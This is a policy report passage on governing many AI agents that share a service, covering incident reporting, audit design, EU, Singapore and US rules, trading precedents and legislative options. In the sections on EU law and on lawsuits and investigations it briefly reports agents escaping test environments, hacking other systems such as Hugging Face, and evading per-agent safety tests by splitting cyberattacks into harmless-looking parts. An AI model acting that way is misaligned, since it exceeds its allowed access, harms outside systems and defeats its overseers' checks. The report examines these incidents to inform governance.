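Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing an environment agree to report incidents to one another. They point out that public databases mostly record failures already known to the public and rarely include the subtler ones companies discover internally, partly because companies fear for their reputations.

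The following report describes an invented overload. Each deadline runs from the time someone discovers the incident.

| Deadline | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | What is happening, and since when | Overload since 09:00 |
| 1 hour | Action so far | Max-min fair shares in force since 09:06 |
| 24 hours | Scale | At the peak, 100 requests a minute received, 40 completed and 60 refused |
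| 24 hours | Agents and deployers | All 100 agents, including 60 from A, B and C that retried together |
| 24 hours | Model, version and settings | A, B and C use the same model, which changed version overnight |
| 24 hours | Who suffered harm | All five deployers; D's hospital alerts arrived up to three minutes late |
| 14 days | Cause, and how certain it is | The new version retries at fixed times; confirmed in a test |
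| 14 days | Evidence | Location and digital fingerprint of the logs |
| 14 days | Correction, and who is responsible | Random delays on retries; a named engineer at each deployer |
| 90 days | Whether the correction worked | No similar overload since |

The one-hour notice goes to every deployer so that they can protect urgent work. It should leave out the cause if nobody knows it yet. A regulator should also receive the later reports if the incident harmed people or spread to other services. The public summary can wait until day 90, unless people need to act sooner.

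The operator also needs a clear rule on what to report. For this service, the rule could cover any overload longer than ten minutes, any shared stock that falls below half its carrying capacity, and any agent that bypasses a limit. The operator could report shorter overloads and near misses as a confidential monthly total.

### Checking that disclosures are true

The operator can check many disclosures against its own logs. If a deployer declares 20 agents but requests arrive under 35 identifiers, the deployer should explain the difference. Model names are harder to verify. The operator can ask the model's supplier for a signed confirmation, or repeat standard tests and ask the deployer about an unannounced upgrade if the answers change suddenly.

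Other facts appear only in the deployer's records, such as how often its own software stopped an agent. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated firms that submit 12 reports, of which an auditor checks four. A firm that knew which four the auditor would check told the truth in those and overstated the other eight by five percentage points, so the audit found nothing wrong. The auditor detected the discrepancy when it picked the reports at random and kept the choice private. A deployer that falsified only three of the 12 would still have about a 25 percent chance of escaping such an audit.

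A firm can also hide an exaggeration by supplying too few records. If a deployer reports a rate of 50 percent, the usual margin of error is about 9.8 percentage points with 100 records and 3.1 points with 1,000, so a five-point overstatement would pass only with the smaller sample. Burnat and Davidson tested a minimum of 500 records, which would give a margin of 4.4 points here. Their simulation assumes that the auditor can find the true figure whenever it looks, so an operator's terms should give auditors access to the original logs.

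Deployers should be able to check the operator as well. If each of the five deployers sends an auditor its own count of refused requests, the counts should add up to the operator's published total.

Competition authorities also reward companies that confess. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. An operator could similarly reduce the penalty for a deployer that reports its own breach first, although the deployer should still pay for any harm. Even then, a deployer would have little reason to confess unless it thought the operator might find out anyway. As with other breaches, the operator should penalize the deployer rather than the agent for a false report because, as Idowu and colleagues note, a developer can easily copy or slightly modify an agent to escape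 its record.

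## What governments require and could add

No general law in the EU, Singapore or the United States limits how much a group of AI agents may take from a shared resource. Existing rules for companies that build AI models, operators of essential services and firms that trade by algorithm each cover part of the problem.

### What EU law requires

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has no separate category for agents, but several of its duties apply to them. The broadest are for companies that provide general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

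The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in running roads, digital infrastructure or supplies of water and electricity. Deployers of these systems must assign people to oversee them and must keep logs for at least six months. An agent that controls part of a power grid could fall under these rules, while one that only buys electricity probably would not. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. Operators should check which date is in force.

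The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This doesn't help a server's operator recognise an agent, because no person is at the other end when the agent sends requests to the server. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, covering deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An overload that ends when traffic falls would rarely qualify.

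The Act's main gap is that it deals with one model and one provider at a time. Suppose A, B and C in the running example use one company's model, and D and E use another's. Both models could pass every test, but nobody has to test the 100 agents together. Small models like those in Johnson's experiment are also far below the threshold for the extra duties.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes a little further by listing a model's tendency to collude, conflict or miscoordinate with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, call it the first governance framework to acknowledge such risks. They warn that testing agents one at a time gives false assurance, because agents judged safe have carried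 out cyberattacks by dividing the work into parts that looked harmless. A provider could respond by testing many copies of its own model together, but it has no right of access to its rivals' agents.

Another EU law, the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), is closer to what a shared service needs. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and cloud computing. They must manage risks to their systems and warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. They must then send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Incidents include events that compromise a service's availability, so a severe overload could count even if every agent did as its deployer intended. However, the directive doesn't specify how operators should share out capacity.

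### Voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists "overwhelming external systems with requests" among the ways agents can cause harm. It warns that testing agents individually can't predict how they will behave together, and that this is even harder to predict when they belong to different organisations. The framework is voluntary, and *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the digital ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance.

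Its advice is mostly for one organisation managing its own agents. In one case study, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles the safest 60 percent without an engineer. This is a sensible way to judge a single action, but it would not reveal an overload.

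Singapore may add to the framework. In October 2026 its government was reviewing its safeguards but maintained that existing guidelines apply to agents, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026). A week later it launched a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit will check the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make. When a member of parliament raised a national digital identity infrastructure in November, the minister replied that the government was working on safeguards and standards for agents, according to *Who answers for AI agents?* (AsiaOne, 2026). If an identity scheme covered agents, operators could use it to link agents' requests to their deployers.

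US federal work on agent standards is also voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Earlier that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST continued its work on agent identity in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

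The proposed project would help a company manage its own agents. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it is not aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones the owner of an open website needs to identify. The standards could still gain force indirectly. *NIST AI Agent Standards*, a note by the law firm Pillsbury, says that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and the terms on which governments buy products.

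In October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI, which they call "super intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to route agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, build ways to stop agents quickly, and coordinate with anyone an incident affects. These practices could keep test agents from straying onto public services.

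But the document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits placed on the agents. If 100 agents each send a request that their deployers wanted, the resulting overload falls outside the definition. The division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying it as future work.

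### Algorithmic trading as a precedent

The most complete binding rules for programs that share a system come from finance. The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II, 2014) has applied since January 2018, along with detailed regulations published in 2017. It puts duties on both trading firms and exchanges, which correspond roughly to deployers and operators.

A firm must test an algorithm outside the live market, confirm that it works with the exchange's systems, and then introduce it within preset limits. Each year the firm must check that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the past six months. An exchange must be able to handle twice the highest number of messages per second it recorded in the previous five years.

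If the hypothetical service received 100 requests in its busiest minute, a similar rule could require it to be able to receive 200, without doubling the number it can complete. It would need to use little of its capacity to refuse the ones it couldn't serve. That would prevent much of the harm in the earlier example, where refusals used up half the capacity.

| Trading rule | What it involves | Would it work on other shared services? |
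|---|---|---|
| Testing | Firms test algorithms before use, and exchanges provide a place to test | Yes, if the operator can run a copy of the service |
| Order limits | Firms cap the size of orders and the number of messages, and exchanges cap each member's orders per second | Yes, with a token bucket for each deployer |
| Kill function | A firm can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and an exchange can cancel a member's orders | Partly: the operator can refuse requests, but only the deployer can stop its agents |
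| Algorithm identifiers | Records show which algorithm was responsible for an order | Only with a registry, and they should also name the underlying model |
| Charges for excessive orders | Exchanges limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades, and national law may let them charge more for cancelled orders | Only after a change to what counts as excessive |

Firms assign the algorithm codes themselves, so the codes alone don't show whether two firms use the same supplier's program. An operator therefore couldn't tell from such codes alone that two deployers' agents are likely to act alike.

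The ratio of unexecuted orders can also make a blameless agent look at fault on a crowded server. In its simplest form, the ratio is the number of orders divided by the number of trades, minus one, so a firm that sends 1,000 orders and completes 50 trades has a ratio of 19. Firms on an exchange cancel many of these orders by choice, whereas the operator of a crowded server refuses requests that an agent still wants completed. If A floods the service and C gets only five of its ten requests through, C's ratio rises from zero to one because of A's requests. A charge for requests above a deployer's fair share would avoid this problem.

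Other parts of the system depend on how markets work. Firms need a licence or membership, so an exchange knows who they are and can exclude them. It also sees every order sent to it. A computing service with five contracted customers is in a similar position, but an open website can't make strangers test their agents or pay a charge.

A firm that lets clients trade through its own connection to an exchange must vet them, limit their orders and remain responsible for them. The same duties could work well for platforms that let customers start agents. These trading rules don't require firms to test all their algorithms together, so a mandatory test of a whole population of agents would go further than the rules do.

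### Bills, a lawsuit and investigations

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, and none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a way to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Their effects on shared resources would differ:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an operator would gain little unless the regulator chose to study groups of agents.
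- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The regulator could ask for tests with many copies, but neither it nor the developer would yet know how many agents deployers would run.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could help the owner of an open site, who has no contract with deployers. The owner would still have to trace the agents, and a court would have to decide whether too many ordinary requests count as an unintended action.

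On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to keep test agents away from other people's systems. The case is about a break-in, so it may not settle much about agents that overload a service they are allowed to use.

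The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts this kind of research, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The investigations could so show whether the Commission can act when a company's internal test agents burden a public service, but they would not create quotas or rules for sharing capacity.

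### Five areas for action

The most direct proposals on groups of agents come from the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz work. Its *New Memo*, published in September 2026, sets out five areas for action. They grew out of a workshop of 40 experts in Paris, held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The last column gives a judgement of how far existing rules already cover each area.

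| Area | What the memo proposes | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent identifiers, registries of models, and infrastructure for tracing responsibility | Algorithm codes in EU trading |
| Evaluate | Tests and sandboxes that show how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion | The EU duty to test the largest models, but not groups |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment at the speed of AI systems | Real-time monitoring in EU trading |
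| Report | Ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures | EU incident reports, mostly for serious events |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and procurement standards that encourage cooperation | General liability law |

These five areas cover most of what operators can't arrange alone. Standard identifiers come first because quotas and claims for damages depend on them. But none of the areas includes a rule for dividing scarce capacity, so an operator could identify, test and monitor every agent and still receive 72 requests for 60 places.

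It is also unclear who should do the work. In *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), which announces a follow-up seminar, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks which actors are best placed to carry out each action. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify risks that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can control. Those risks are the strongest candidates for legislation.

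### Comparing the options

The next table compares five policies that a government could adopt. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Policy | Cost | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on operators | Moderate, and mostly on the operator | Fairly quick where a regulator already exists | Every agent that uses the service |
| Registration of deployers | Small for each deployer, but someone has to run and police the registry | Slow, because it needs common identifiers | Deployers that register |
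| Population tests for critical infrastructure | High | Moderate | A few services where failure would do the most harm |
| Procurement terms | Low | Quick, as contracts come up for renewal | Government suppliers and operators under contract |
| Liability | Low until someone sues | Slow, because courts have to settle the details | Anyone the victim can trace and who can pay |

Legal duties on service operators reach the most agents, including unregistered ones and those run from abroad. A law could require operators of important services to measure capacity under heavy load, publish their rule for sharing it, limit each user's requests and rehearse a restart. It should exempt small sites and charities, which would otherwise have to pay for protection against other organisations' agents.

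Registration appears inexpensive, but it is easy to design badly. If only deployers with more than 50 agents had to register, none of the five organisations in the example would have to, although together they run 100 agents. A threshold based on how much a deployer uses a particular service would work better, but the service's operator would have to measure that use.

Population tests can be expensive. The plan described earlier had 12 settings, so an operator that tested each one 59 times would need 708 runs. If each run lasted an hour and the agents sent 50 requests a minute, they would send about 2.1 million requests. At two cents each, those requests would cost about $42,000, not counting the cost of building a copy of the service or repeating the test for a new model. That expense can be justified for a power grid but not for a small public database.

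Governments can use procurement terms to act without waiting for legislation. A city that buys charging equipment could require random start times, as British law already does, and a ministry that buys computing services could ask for fair shares and tested stop controls. Suppliers may then offer the same features to other customers. The terms would not bind deployers that do no business with the government.

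Liability could reach much further, but Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a proposal to reduce liability for deployers that log and disclose what their agents do. This would give investigators better records, but a deployer can accurately log an overload without doing anything to prevent it, and the victim would then bear more of the loss. It would be fairer to reduce the deployer's fine but not the victim's compensation.

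### The case against early general rules

Critics of early regulation can point out that the evidence changes quickly. A law requiring operators to broadcast the tip that worked in the two-road experiment would have started to make journeys longer once deployers upgraded to GPT-6 Luna at its default setting. Requiring models from several suppliers might achieve little, because those models often make the same choices.

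A general rule would also have to set different limits for capacity that renews and stocks that can run out. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Where the operator knows its deployers, as in the running example, a contract can already set quotas, deposits and penalties. The parties can also change a contract faster than a legislature can amend a law.

These are good reasons not to write a particular sharing rule, message or mix of models into law. They are weaker reasons not to require someone to take responsibility for each agent, or operators of critical services to keep logs and test their stop controls. These requirements would still be useful if the next model behaved quite differently. They would also produce better evidence, which voluntary reporting has been slow to do.

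Contracts don't help the owner of an open website, who has no agreement with the agents' deployers. Voluntary identifiers may not spread on their own, because deployers have little reason to sign requests until many operators check signatures, and few operators will benefit from checking until signing is common.

If governments wait for a disaster, new rules may also take years to arrive. MiFID II began to apply more than seven years after the flash crash of 2010. Exchanges could protect themselves in the meantime because they knew their members and controlled access, but an open website can't identify its users or restrict access in the same way.

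Governments could begin with procurement terms and with duties on operators of critical infrastructure, and require population tests for the few services whose failure would endanger people. General registration should wait for an identifier standard that works for outside agents. Each new duty should have a review date, perhaps after three years, by which the regulator must publish what it has learned from the logs and tests.
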